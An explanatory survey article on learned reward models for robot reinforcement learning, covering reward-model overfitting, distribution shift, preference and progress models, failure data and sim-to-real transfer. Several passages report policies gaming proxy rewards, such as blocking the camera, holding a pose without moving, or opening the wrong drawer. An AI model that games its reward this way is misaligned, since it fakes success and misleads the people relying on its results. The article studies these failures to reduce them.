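# Learned rewards as dense rewards in reinforcement learning: overfitting, distribution shift and changed objectives

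## Learned rewards, task rewards and where scoring errors come from

Reinforcement learning methods train a machine by trial and error. The machine tries actions and receives numbers called rewards, and a training algorithm adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. In many tasks, the only reward that people can specify with confidence comes at the end, when the attempt has succeeded or failed, and learning from so little feedback is slow. Practitioners therefore often train a separate neural network, called a reward model, to score every step, and train the machine to maximise those scores. This can go wrong in two ways. The reward model may give a high score to a step that does not deserve it. Even accurate scores, when added to the reward for the real goal, can change which behaviour gets the highest total reward.

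The example here is a robot arm that inserts a peg into a hole. *PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026) trained a real arm to do this with a 3D-printed peg and a clearance of about 2 mm on the diameter. The *state* is the situation at one moment, which here means where the arm, the peg and the board are and how they are moving. The robot has no direct access to the full state. It receives only an *observation*, which here consists of two images from cameras on the wrist and the position, orientation and velocity of the gripper. An *action* is a small change in the gripper's position and orientation, and the robot carries out ten of them a second. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that chooses an action from the observation. A *rollout* is one recorded attempt from start to end, which on this task lasts at most 150 steps, or 15 seconds.

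Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected *discounted return*, the sum of the rewards in a rollout with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. According to Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it keeps the sum of rewards finite in tasks that never end and favours reaching the goal quickly. Johannsmeier and Narang set γ to 0.97. If seating the peg gives a reward of 1 and ends the rollout, the return is 0.97²² ≈ 0.51 for success at step 22, roughly when their trained policy succeeds, and about 0.01 for success at step 150.

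In a peg-insertion task, the *task reward* is 1 when the peg is seated and 0 otherwise. It directly measures whether the goal is achieved, and it is *sparse* because it is zero at nearly every step. A *dense* reward is nonzero at all or nearly all steps, for instance whenever the tip of the peg moves closer to the hole.

### Why sparse rewards get replaced

An untrained policy moves the gripper more or less at random and may go through hundreds of rollouts without seating the peg once. Each of these rollouts returns 0, whether the peg scraped the rim of the hole or only moved through the air, so the algorithm cannot use the returns to rank them. When a rollout does succeed, its dozens of actions share a single reward of 1, although some helped and others nearly ruined the attempt. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a survey by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), notes that success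 signals in general cannot distinguish an action that advances the task from one that changes nothing or undoes earlier work, and that this problem grows with the length of the task.

Sparse rewards can still work. The HIL-SERL system, which *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes, uses only a sparse reward and a small penalty for needless gripper movements on most of its tasks. It makes up for the missing guidance with 20 to 30 human demonstrations and an operator who takes over when the robot gets stuck. Johannsmeier and Narang built on that method, and their final peg policy succeeded in all 100 test attempts. However, the method requires a person next to the robot during training, and dense rewards are attractive largely because they could remove that requirement.

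For a long time experts wrote dense rewards by hand. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 experts, 92% of whom had arrived at their latest reward function by trial and error. The researchers then gave 30 people trained in the field an hour each to solve a toy problem. An agent on a small grid must keep itself fed for as many steps as possible, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and food and water are in different corners. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not hungry and thirsty or not thirsty.

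Just over half of the participants (53%) submitted rewards that failed to encode the task in every layout of the grid. One participant gave 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty, reasoning that this was better than being hungry and thirsty. The best policy under that reward is to stand at the water and drink forever. Most participants had rated how good each state was in itself, whereas the algorithm adds the ratings up over time. All but one or two participants added extra rewards of this kind, although the available algorithms could have learned from the sparse reward alone.

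Booth and colleagues also report that 68% of the participants they could assess (15 of 22) had overfitted their rewards, meaning that a reward suited one learning algorithm or group of settings and did badly with others. This is different from a reward model overfitting its training data. Their larger computational test supports the finding. When they ranked 5,196 reward functions by results under γ = 0.99 and again under γ = 0.8, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.07. These results come from one small gridworld and mostly student participants, so the percentages should not be applied to robotics laboratories. The mistake about adding up is still relevant to learned rewards, because the policy is still trained to maximize their sum.

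### Three kinds of reward model

A *success classifier* takes camera images and outputs the probability that the task is done. To train theirs, Johannsmeier and Narang drove the arm by remote control and held down a button whenever the goal had been reached, which gave them about 1,500 positive and 3,000 negative images per task. They included near misses among the negatives, such as a half-inserted or crooked part, because these reduce false positives. The network learned to predict the label by minimising cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the predicted probability moves away from the right answer. During policy training, the robot received a reward of 1 whenever the output passed 0.85. A classifier with a threshold gives a sparse reward, but practitioners who want a dense one can use the probability itself as the reward.

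HIL-SERL uses less data, typically 200 positive and 1,000 negative images, which take about five minutes to collect. Its classifiers generally exceed 95% accuracy, but a network that always output "not done" would already reach 83% on data with the same mix. The classifier also scores every step, so small error rates per frame add up. If 1% of unsuccessful frames were misclassified as successes, and the errors were independent, 78% of failed 150-step rollouts would contain at least one false success. Errors tend to cluster in neighbouring frames, so the real figure would be lower.

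A *preference model* learns from comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips one to two seconds long and asked which was better. For the peg, one clip might show it sliding towards the hole and the other might show it jamming. The network gives every step a reward, and R(A) is the sum of those rewards over clip A. The Bradley–Terry model turns the two sums into a probability that a person prefers A to B:

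P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

If the sums differ by 1, the formula predicts that people choose the clip with the higher sum 73% of the time; if they differ by 3, it predicts 95%. Training minimises the cross-entropy between these predictions and the actual choices. People had to judge less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. Comparisons between clips of equal length don't determine the zero point of the reward. Adding 0.1 to the reward of every step leaves the predicted choices unchanged, but it raises the total reward of long rollouts more than that of short ones. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the rewards to an average of zero before training on them.

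*Progress models* estimate how much of the task is done, usually from 0 to 1. The easiest way to get labels is from elapsed time, which requires no annotation of individual frames. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) labels frame t of a successful video with T frames as t/T, so in a 40-frame video of a peg insertion, frame 10 gets 0.25 and frame 40 gets 1. Its network learns by cross-entropy to predict a distribution over ten bins between 0 and 1, and outputs the mean of that distribution as its estimate.

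The weakness is the assumption that progress is proportional to time. If the operator holds the peg still above the hole for ten of those 40 frames to line it up, the label rises by 0.25 while nothing in the picture changes. Zhang and colleagues list this among the main limitations of current progress models, since real tasks have plateaus, jumps and setbacks. *TimeRewarder* (2025) presents a related method that learns the distance in time between pairs of frames from expert videos, and acknowledges that the method has trouble with frequent back-and-forth motion. Failed attempts are harder still, because t/T makes no sense as a label when the peg approaches the hole, jams and backs off.

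Liang and colleagues respond by training one network on all three signals: progress on successful videos, preferences between pairs of videos, and success labels. They can then use a failed attempt without labeling its progress, by marking a successful attempt as better. *Grana* (2026) instead computes progress curves from marked subtask boundaries and judgments of how good each action was. The curves drop when the current subtask fails but keep the credit for completed subtasks.

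### Where the errors come from

Any of these models can give wrong scores if its **training data are too few or too one-sided**. Suppose every successful peg video ends with the gripper low over the board. The gripper's height then predicts progress about as well as insertion does, and the network may rely on either. If it relies on height, it fits its training data well but also gives a high score when the robot is pressing the peg against the board beside the hole. This is called reward-model overfitting. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) describes the same problem with a coffee cup. From demonstrations that keep the cup away from a laptop, a robot may learn to avoid laptops, although the person meant that liquids should stay away from electronics. *RARM* (2026) describes the risk that progress models give high rewards to states that look plausible but are physically wrong.

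**A new environment** can cause errors even when the reward model captured the right goal on its training data. In an example from Amin and colleagues, a reward learned from packing a paintbrush may give an arbitrary value to modelling clay, although both are art supplies. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) gives an earlier example, in which a robot that gets its reward from a terrain classifier encounters lava. The classifier has no sensible output for lava, so the reward is arbitrary and the robot may drive into the lava.

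In the peg task, the obvious case of distribution shift is a reward model trained in simulation and then used on a real arm. Glare on a white peg and a white board changes the images. The physics also changes. The real peg can shift slightly in the gripper's fingers, so a gripper position that meant "inserted" in simulation may now mean that the peg has wedged at the rim. More simulator videos will not fix this unless they cover these differences.

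The remaining source is **the policy itself**, which training pushes towards whatever the reward model overrates. This can happen without a change of environment or any systematic bias. Suppose 100 candidate behaviours all have a true value of 0.5, and the reward model's scores are right on average but have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average score across the group is about 0.5, but the largest of 100 such errors is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations. The optimiser therefore picks the most overrated candidate, which has a score of around 0.75 and a true value of 0.5. The excess grows as the optimiser searches more candidates, from about 0.15 with 10 to about 0.39 with 10,000.

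Selection also does some good when the candidates really differ. If their true values have a standard deviation of 0.05, the winner has an average score of 0.78 and an average true value of 0.56, so selection raises the true value, but by much less than it raises the score.

Unlike the noise in this lottery, a reward network's errors are not redrawn on every rollout. They recur on particular observations, such as the peg pressed against the board beside the hole, and training can steer the policy back to them repeatedly. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new comparisons during training kept the policy from exploiting such weaknesses. Liang and colleagues point out that reward models in use often have to score failures that arise from the policy's own exploration and lie far from the training data. The policy can thus cause a distribution shift even when the robot and table stay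 the same.

A common restraint is the *KL penalty*, a cost on how far the trained policy π moves from the initial policy π₀. Training then maximises

E[R(τ)] − β · KL(π‖π₀), with KL(π‖π₀) = E[log(π(τ)/π₀(τ))]

where τ is a rollout of the trained policy, R(τ) is its learned reward and β sets the price of moving away. The purpose is to keep the policy near behaviour that it already produced before training, which is also behaviour on which people can check the scores. The best policy under this objective has a simple form: it multiplies the initial probability of each rollout by exp(R(τ)/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one.

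*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses that form to explain a failure on a different task, in which a robot has to open the middle one of several drawers. The Robometer model scores an attempt that opens the upper drawer about as highly as one that opens the middle one, and far above an attempt that opens nothing. In an invented example, 15% of the initial rollouts succeed, 15% open the wrong drawer and 70% open nothing, with scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, and β is 0.25. Reweighting more than doubles both the success rate and the rate of opening the wrong drawer, to 38% each, and the remaining 24% of rollouts open nothing.

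Their simulated experiments showed the same pattern. Training on Robometer's scores raised success by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. Training on the simulator's own record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures roughly unchanged. On a real arm, the initial policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, the policies trained on Robometer in 24.2%, and those trained on true completion in 10.0%. Since the task and training method were the same for both rewards, the additional failures can be attributed to Robometer's scores. A KL penalty would slow this drift toward the wrong drawer, but it would not change which rollouts the reward model overrates.

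### Potential-based shaping

A policy can also learn the wrong behavior from correct scores. Suppose the reward at each step is the task reward plus the output of a perfect progress model, and the rollout ends when the peg is seated. Like the drinking agent in the gridworld, a policy that stops with the peg just above the hole and collects 0.9 per step until time runs out can get more total reward than one that seats the peg.

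*Potential-based shaping* is a way of adding guidance without this side effect. It pays for changes in a score and not for the score itself:

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here r is the task reward, s and s′ are the states before and after the action, and the potential Φ is any function that scores states, such as a progress model. Murphy restates a proof from 1999 that adding a term of this form does not change the best policy. With γ = 0.97, moving the peg from a progress of 0.4 to 0.5 adds 0.085 and moving it back subtracts 0.112, so the arm gains nothing by moving the peg back and forth.

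## Choosing the data that train the reward model

Most reward models learn mainly from good behaviour. Robot datasets consist largely of successful demonstrations, and a preference model trained alongside a policy receives better clips as the policy improves. A reward model that overfits such data may give arbitrary scores to the mistakes that new policies make. The remedies add information, from different sources, about bad behaviour or about where the scores stop being reliable.

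### When a better policy leaves a worse reward

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied the preference method of Christiano and colleagues. In that method, one policy, which McKinney and colleagues call the *sampler*, produces the clips for comparison while training on the reward model as it develops. Researchers usually judge the method by the sampler's final performance. McKinney and colleagues instead froze the finished reward model and used it to train a new policy, the *relearner*, starting from random behaviour. If the reward model has captured the task, the relearner should do about as well as the sampler.

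Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that has to run. Its true reward is forward speed minus a penalty for large actions. A program generated the preferences from this true reward with the Bradley–Terry formula, so the researchers could measure exactly how well every policy did. Every run used 2,000 comparisons between 50-step clips, with 40 comparisons in each of 50 rounds. The researchers varied the sampler's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps, or from 20,000 to 160,000 steps per round. For each number of training steps, they trained ten reward models and five relearners per reward model.

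Larger budgets led to better samplers but worse relearners, probably because they changed the mix of clips in the dataset. With 8 million steps, the sampler soon ran well, so the clips came overwhelmingly from fast running. With 1 million steps, they covered the range from poor to good running much more evenly. McKinney and colleagues hypothesise that the high-budget reward model overfitted to good running and was trained on too few clips of the transition from stumbling to running. This need not hurt the sampler, which has left the stumbling stage by the time the reward model reaches its final form, but a relearner has to start there. In the peg task, the equivalent would be a reward model that ranks two nearly seated pegs correctly but cannot detect whether an arm in mid-air is getting closer to the hole.

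The experiment varied the budget rather than the clips themselves, so it supports this explanation but does not rule out others. In a simpler problem, a 10×10 grid with a reward in one corner, larger budgets did not noticeably hurt the relearners. This was true even though the learned rewards drifted away from the true reward after 400,000 steps, as measured by a distance that ignores differences of scale and potential-based shaping. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a sampler on such a small grid either finds the best policy in every round or fails to explore at all, which makes a gradual decline unlikely.

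Another of their experiments concerned places the sampler rarely visits. A wall divides a 20×20 grid into two rooms, with a gap two cells wide, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inside room. The samplers learned to stay there, so they supplied few clips from the outside room. The comparisons therefore barely constrained the reward network's outputs for the outside cells, and it sometimes scored one of them higher than any inside cell. With a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero.

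The researchers then trained five networks on resampled versions of the comparisons and averaged their normalised outputs. With this ensemble, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler, and the samplers' own results hardly changed. Networks that share training data tend to give similar outputs where they have data and different outputs where they have none, so averaging reduces the spurious peaks. If the five errors at an unvisited cell were independent, the standard deviation of their average would be 45% of a single network's.

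The study is limited because HalfCheetah's true reward is almost a linear function of the network's inputs, the preferences were synthetic, and the ensemble result comes from a gridworld. Ibarz and colleagues had seen relearning failures in Atari games in 2018, but McKinney and colleagues leave open whether those had the same cause. They also warn that ensembles and shorter sampler training may not help at larger scale.

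Someone who only wants a policy for one environment can keep the sampler and discard the reward model. Developers of general-purpose robot reward models need the reward model itself. They freeze it and then use it to train policies whose rollouts it has never scored, so every use is a case of relearning.

### States missing from the training data

A wider range of behaviour in the training data does not remove the problem. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) uses the term *reward delusion* for a state that is far from the annotated data and that the reward model scores much too highly. The paper's reward models learned from camera images labelled with the true reward, in three simulated tasks: walking, lifting a banana-shaped object and stacking two cubes. The training rollouts came from every stage of another policy's training, from random exploration to convergence,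 so they contained plenty of poor behaviour.

Policies still found ways to earn high learned rewards without doing the task. The walker held a walking pose without moving. The lifting arm dropped the object but got a high reward because the gripper was outside the camera's view. The stacking arm blocked the camera's view of every object. The training data ranged from bad to good behavior, but these tricks fell outside that range.

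Xu and Denil add another network, a discriminator, which judges whether a state resembles the annotated states closely enough for the reward model to be reliable. If the discriminator's output is 0.5 or less, the policy receives no reward for that state. The annotated states serve as positive examples. It would be natural to use the policy's own states as negative examples, but many of them are ordinary states that the reward model scores correctly. A network that has to reject them all can only succeed by memorising the annotated set. Xu and Denil therefore treat the policy's states as an unlabelled mixture of reliable and unreliable ones, and minimise

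L = η · R⁺(annotated) + max(−β, R⁻(unlabelled) − η · R⁻(annotated))

Here R⁺ is the network's average loss on a set of states if all of them are treated as "reliable", and R⁻ is its average loss if all of them are treated as "unreliable". The number η is the assumed share of reliable states in the unlabelled pool.

Suppose that share is one half. R⁻(unlabelled) then includes a penalty for accepting the reliable half of the pool, which the network should accept. The annotated states can stand in for that half, so subtracting 0.5 · R⁻(annotated) cancels this penalty and leaves the loss on the unreliable half. The true value of that loss cannot be negative, but a flexible network can push the estimate below zero by overfitting. The max, with a small tolerance β, stops the network from benefiting from this.

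The same loss works for learning from demonstrations alone. The usual method, adversarial imitation, trains a discriminator to tell an expert's demonstrations from the policy's rollouts and rewards the policy for looking like the expert. This treats every rollout as a failure, even if it succeeds. Once the policy is good, only irrelevant details such as the lighting distinguish its rollouts from the demonstrations. In the lifting task, the standard discriminator kept recognising the demonstrations it had trained on, but became less and less likely to recognise other demonstrations by the same expert. A discriminator that treated rollouts as a mixture of successes and failures recognised both groups of demonstrations throughout.

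When reward models were trained on annotated states, the new loss produced policies that performed optimally in stacking and, in lifting, comparably to policies trained on the true reward. A discriminator that counted all the policy's states as negatives did about as well in stacking at first and then deteriorated. Xu and Denil also tried an ensemble and used the lowest of its members' scores. This helped early in the walking task, but the policy soon got worse because none of the members was reliable in the states the policy had reached. McKinney and colleagues' ensemble helped with errors that differed between networks, but neither the average nor the minimum corrects the error when every network scores the same image too high.

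The method's weak point is η. The discriminator rejects everything if η is too low and accepts everything if it is too high. Xu and Denil found the best value for lifting, 0.5, by trial and kept η fixed, although the share it represents changes as the policy improves. They leave a principled way of choosing it to future work.

### How robot reward models rank bad behaviour

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three recent robot reward models with human judgments. They used RoboArena, a benchmark in which people at several sites run policies on real robots, score each rollout from 0 to 100 and explain which of two rollouts they prefer. ReWiND was trained on successful demonstrations and altered copies of them. GVL uses GPT-5, a general vision-language model (a network that takes images and text), to rate the frames of a video. Robo-Dopamine is a vision-language model trained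 further to predict progress. The researchers added up each model's rewards over a rollout and measured how often the totals ranked two rollouts of the same task in the same order as the human scores. Random guessing gives 0.5.

The models' accuracy was 0.72 to 0.77 on picking up and placing objects, in the low or mid 0.6s on reorienting objects and pouring, and between 0.52 and 0.62 on using tools. In one video from the researchers' own robot, the arms lift a lid and put it on the table but knock it into a bowl they were instructed to avoid, and all the models give high rewards. In another, a robot pours nuts from a cup and spills some beside the plate, while the scores from GVL and ReWiND keep rising. Most of the motion in both videos looks like progress. Summing the rewards may explain some of the disagreement, since a slow, poor rollout can collect more reward than a quick, good one.

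Tian and colleagues then added examples of failures to GVL's prompt. Written descriptions alone made little difference, but adding videos of real failures raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and pushing. For pouring and tool use, accuracy rose by about 10%, but only when the prompt also showed how the reward should change from step to step during a failure. The researchers got these step-by-step rewards from GVL itself, by sampling ten sets of scores for a pair of rollouts and keeping one that agreed with the human preference.

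This supports the paper's call for more data on failures only indirectly, because the descriptions of failures went into a prompt rather than into training, and they came from evaluators' comments on the same tasks used in the test. The paper also argues against leaving the data unchanged and having the model report its uncertainty instead. A developer who has only successful examples cannot check the rate of false positives.

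Real failures take up robot time and can damage equipment, and people who collect data for imitation learning usually discard failed attempts. Much of the recent work on robot reward models therefore looks for easier ways to teach a network about failure.

### Making failures out of successful videos

The cheapest method is to run a successful video backwards. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, start from the familiar progress label t/T and add videos of other tasks, for which the right score is 0. For an instruction z, a matching video o and a video o′ of a different task, the progress loss is

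Σₜ (R(o₁…oₜ, z) − t/T)² + Σₜ R(o′₁…o′ₜ, z)²

They then cut the matching video at a random frame i, append the previous k frames in reverse order, and add the loss

Σₜ₌₁…ᵢ (R(o₁…oₜ, z) − t/T)² + Σₜ₌₁…ₖ (R(o₁…oᵢ, oᵢ₋₁…oᵢ₋ₜ, z) − (i − t)/T)²

When a 40-frame video of a peg insertion is cut at frame 30 and then rewound by ten frames, the peg approaches the hole and then retreats. The label rises to 0.75 and then falls to 0.5, so the network can no longer do well by always scoring later frames higher.

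On the training demonstrations, the reward model's scores had a perfect rank correlation with time (1.00), whether or not the training data included rewound videos. Rewound videos helped when the model had to rank failed, nearly successful and successful rollouts from partly trained policies on 17 new simulated tasks. The rank correlation with the true order was 0.82 with rewinding and 0.56 without.

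Another variant of the model received each frame's position in the video as input. It tracked progress in new successful videos better than the standard version (0.85 against 0.79) but ranked rollouts worse (0.71 against 0.82). Zhang, Luo and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because the network can learn to output a rising reward whatever the video shows. A developer who tested only on successful videos would have picked this variant, even though it ranks rollouts worse.

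Policies trained with ReWiND succeeded in 79% of attempts on eight new tasks in the Meta-World simulator, about twice the rate of the best competing reward model. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of training raised average success over five tasks from 12% to 68%. In these experiments, the policy also received a bonus when a person or the simulator signalled success, so the results were not due to the learned reward alone.

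Rewinding can only produce failures that look like a success in reverse. It can imitate a cup slipping out of the gripper, but not a lid hitting a bowl or a peg jamming beside the hole. A pouring video played in reverse shows nuts flying up into the cup. The ReWiND paper argues that such impossible sequences do no harm because a policy never produces them, but for the same reason they teach the model nothing about real spills. The model also gave poor scores to a successful dish-scrubbing demonstration in which the sponge was partly hidden. The model did not help policies that confidently performed the wrong task, partly because the training method kept them close to their initial behaviour.

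A video of a robot completing one task can also serve as an example of failure if it is paired with a different instruction. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, used this to produce a large set of negative examples. A vision-language model described each successful video, and a language model proposed other instructions that the video would fulfil only partly or not at all. For a video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot, the new instruction might be to put the pepper on the shelf, which would earn some credit, or to clean the pot, which would earn none. A further check discarded labels that did not fit. They also cut successful videos short while keeping the original instruction, added real rollouts from RoboArena with human scores, and trained the reward model to grade each finished attempt from 1 to 5.

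Removing the relabelled and shortened videos raised the smaller model's average error from 0.845 to 1.450 points on that scale. Removing only the shortened ones raised it to 1.075. On the RoboArena part of the test, however, the error was 0.806 with all the data and 0.797 without the artificial negatives. Lee and colleagues conclude that real failures from one type of robot do not prepare a model for other robots, and that the artificial ones fill this gap.

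The evidence for the last step is weaker than the large improvement makes it seem. Apart from RoboArena, the test data come from successful demonstrations and from negatives made by the same relabelling and cutting, although people checked every example. The improvement therefore shows that the model learned to recognise this kind of negative. No one has measured how much the step helps with natural failures on other robots.

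The larger RoboReward model, which had an error of 0.665, improved policies on real robots. When its grades were the only reward, the success rate rose from 5% to 50% for moving a toy monkey onto a towel and from 10% to 80% for opening a drawer. When a human judge replaced the model, the success rates were 75% and 90%. In three simulated tasks, a reward model's accuracy had a correlation of 0.83 with the success of policies trained on it, so reducing the model's error is worthwhile.

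In relabelled videos, the robot always moves competently but does something other than what the instruction asks, so examples of collisions, slips and clumsy grasps have to come from the RoboArena rollouts. Relabelling should cover cases where the robot picks up the wrong object, but Liang and colleagues found that RoboReward often gave these the highest grade in real-robot training.

### Learning from real and simulated failures

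Liang and colleagues train Robometer to compare videos, which lets it learn from real failures. Some pairs show a success and a failure at the same task. Others show two different tasks with the instruction for one of them, or a video and its rewound copy. They cut every video down to eight frames so that the network could not judge quality by length. Their dataset contains more than a million trajectories, many of them failed or mediocre, from 21 types of robot.

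They tested each ingredient separately on scenes absent from the training data, using a rank correlation between the model's final scores and the true order of failed, mediocre and successful attempts:

| Training signal | Agreement with time in successful videos | Ranking of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Progress and comparisons, no real failures | 0.95 | 0.54 |
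| Progress and comparisons, with real failures | 0.94 | 0.64 |

Adding comparisons improved ranking the most, even though they did not yet include real failures. Agreement with time barely changed, so that measure again did not show the difference. In a smaller simulated experiment, the real failures contributed more. Comparisons raised the ranking score from 0.63 to 0.74, and 1,929 failed attempts raised it to 0.92.

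The method and the amount of data both matter. RoboReward's smaller model, which starts from the same vision-language model as Robometer, scored 0.50 on the same ranking test. Robometer scored 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data and 0.64 when trained on its own. ReWiND's much smaller network scored 0.01 even when trained on the full million trajectories, so failure data helped little in a network without broad visual knowledge.

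On a real robot arm, training with Robometer raised the success rate for putting a bowl on a table from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for RoboReward. On a two-stage task with a pot and a lid, Robometer raised the success rate from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward brought no improvement.

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the model may miss rare, subtle or task-specific failures and lose track of important events in very long tasks. It was worst at detecting failures in folding a towel. The wrong-drawer errors that Luo and colleagues measured suggest a further problem with distinguishing similar objects. If a training pair combines two tasks drawn from a million trajectories, the tasks will usually look very different, so the network sees few examples that require it to tell one drawer from another. RoboReward's instructions include deliberate near misses, which should provide better training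 for this, but RoboReward still has trouble with wrong objects.

In simulation, researchers can stage a particular failure and know when it happens. *DenseReward* (Fang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) divides a task into reaching, grasping, lifting, moving and placing, then disturbs one stage. Switching off collision avoidance produces a collision. Shifting the grasp target makes the gripper close on air, and random rotations during transport make the object fall. Small random joint movements produce a jittery but otherwise normal attempt. In the last type of attempt, the robot collides with something, plans a new path and recovers.

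The reward label rises until the failure and then falls, or rises again if the robot recovers. Automatic checks discard attempts in which the disturbance did not have the intended effect, such as when a shifted gripper still grasps the object.

The simulator produced 12,481 of the 26,579 episodes in the dataset, and the rest came from existing simulated and real data. The model scores every step from 0 to 1. Its average error was 0.081, compared with 0.131 for a version trained without failures. Fang and colleagues report much larger errors for RoboReward (0.230 for the larger model) and Robometer (0.366). Part of that gap may come from the labels, because a competing model's error rises whenever it scores partial progress differently from the labelling rules, even if it ranks attempts correctly.

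DenseReward's error on real robot videos was 0.259, about three times its error in the main simulator, although its training data included nearly 3,000 real episodes. When the researchers added its scores to the training of a real arm, success rose from 60% to 80% at stacking cups and from 40% to 70% at putting a ball in a basket. Each figure comes from ten trials, so the gains are two and three extra successes, which could easily be due to chance.

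The list of staged failures also limits what the model can learn. The failures suit picking and placing, and include nothing like a peg wedging at the rim of a hole or a tool slipping. Recovery is on the list but has only 255 episodes, while every other type has more than 2,200, so the model may undervalue a policy that makes a mistake and corrects it.

### Scoring motion without negative examples

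Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Reward*, use no failures at all. Their model learns from successful robot demonstrations and videos of people handling objects. Given the instruction and the last few frames, it predicts how the scene would change over the next half-second if the task were going well. It represents this change as an arrow between two points in the space of a vision network's internal features. A second arrow represents the change that actually happened. The score compares the two:

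score = a · m − 0.3 · (1 − m), limited to the range from −1 to 1

Here a is the cosine of the angle between the arrows (1 for the same direction, −1 for opposite directions), and m is the shorter arrow's length divided by the longer arrow's length. Motion in the right direction at half the expected size gets 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35. Motion of the right size in the opposite direction gets −1.

A progress model gives the hovering peg a reward of 0.9 per step, whereas Dream2Reward gives it about −0.3 if its model predicts that the peg will move down but almost nothing moves.

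On 400 real-robot trajectories, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen success got a higher average score than a randomly chosen failure. The figure was 95% for Dream2Reward, 93% for Robometer and 41% for Robo-Dopamine. The test is easier than it looks because 200 of the 234 successes were human demonstrations, while all 166 failures came from a policy. A score that ranked human demonstrations above policy rollouts, but ordered the rollouts at random, would also reach 93%.

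A comparison on RoboArena rollouts avoids this problem because policies produced all the rollouts. In rollouts that people rated low, Dream2Reward scored 74.5% of steps below its own median for the task, and Robometer scored 41.3% of steps below its own.

The researchers also used each reward model to label a fixed set of demonstrations and rollouts, then used the labels to improve a policy on four real tasks. The policy succeeded in 34.5% of trials with Dream2Reward, 28% with Robometer and 17% without a learned reward, over 200 trials each. Dream2Reward beat Robometer on all four tasks, but a difference of 6.5 points over that many trials could be due to chance. In simulation, policies trained on Dream2Reward almost always closed a drawer and a microwave, while those trained on Robo-Dopamine closed neither. The researchers did not rerun Robometer in that experiment.

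Training without negatives shifts the overfitting problem to the prediction of successful motion. In a scene unlike any demonstration, the predicted arrow may be wrong, and good motion will then score low or bad motion will score high. A valid but unusual way of doing the task could also score low because it differs from the demonstrations. With the half-second window, there is also a risk that a gripper that has lost the peg but keeps moving smoothly towards the hole could still score high, unless the few recent frames show the model that the peg is gone.

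## Moving a reward model from simulation to the real environment

A simulator stores the position of every object, so it can compute the right reward for any state. It can also produce any number of failures without damaging equipment. A reward model trained in simulation often becomes less accurate when it scores a real robot, as DenseReward did.

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2026) distinguishes two main differences between a simulator and the real world. The *perception gap* is the difference between what simulated and real sensors record in the same state, such as the glare on a white peg. The *dynamics gap* is the difference in what happens next when the robot takes the same action in the same state. For example, a peg may slide into the simulated hole but wedge at the rim of the real one. Contact between objects is a major source of the dynamics gap. Real materials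 deform under pressure and their friction changes with speed, but simulators save computing time by treating contacts as single points or as springs.

Amin and colleagues use the term *reward misspecification* when a model has learned the wrong goal, like the one that scores the gripper's height. They use *out-of-distribution misgeneralisation* when a model has learned the right goal but misjudges unfamiliar inputs, such as images with glare. Making real images look simulated could remove the errors caused by glare, but a model that scores height would overrate a wedged peg even in a perfectly translated image.

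### When the appearance changes

Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding DINO*, trained a reward model entirely on simulated tasks, such as opening doors, pressing buttons and picking up a cube. The model takes two camera images and a written goal and outputs one number. The researchers left its image network, the general-purpose vision network DINOv3, unchanged and trained only a small network on top of it. As in a preference model, they trained this network on pairs of moments from the same task to give the higher score to the moment with the higher true reward. The model therefore learns which of two states is better but not their exact rewards. The 770 training rollouts include random as well as expert actions because a policy learning from scratch starts out close to random. On new simulated rollouts of the same tasks, the model ranked more than 80% of pairs correctly when their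 rewards differed by 6% to 70% of the task's reward range.

To test the model on hardware, Krack and colleagues included a simulated copy of their laboratory's cube-picking setup in the training data, then recorded expert rollouts on the real arm. They had no true rewards for these recordings, so they could only judge by eye whether the predicted rewards fitted the video. As with ReWiND, a sensible reward curve on an expert rollout is little evidence of how the model scores failures. Krack and colleagues trained policies with their reward only in simulation, on eight of the training tasks.

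The model was also tested on closing a drawer after being trained only on opening one. The share of correctly ranked pairs fell from 0.93 to 0.51, which is close to guessing. Part of the drop occurred because the simulator's own reward for closing the drawer is almost all-or-nothing. On expert rollouts, the rank correlation with the true order fell less, from 0.94 to 0.72. The images still came from the same simulator, so a model can lose accuracy on a new task even without a difference between simulated and real images.

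Another approach is to change the real images. Yang, Zu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model*, present a system called XIPER, which combines two networks. One learns from expert videos to predict the next frame from up to 16 earlier ones. The other translates images from the learning robot's environment into the style of the expert videos. The translator learns from random behaviour in both environments, 50 episodes in each, and nobody has to match individual frames. The reward is

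r = ln p(translated current frame | translated earlier frames)

It is high when the robot moves as the expert in the videos would. During policy training, the researchers add a bonus for exploration.
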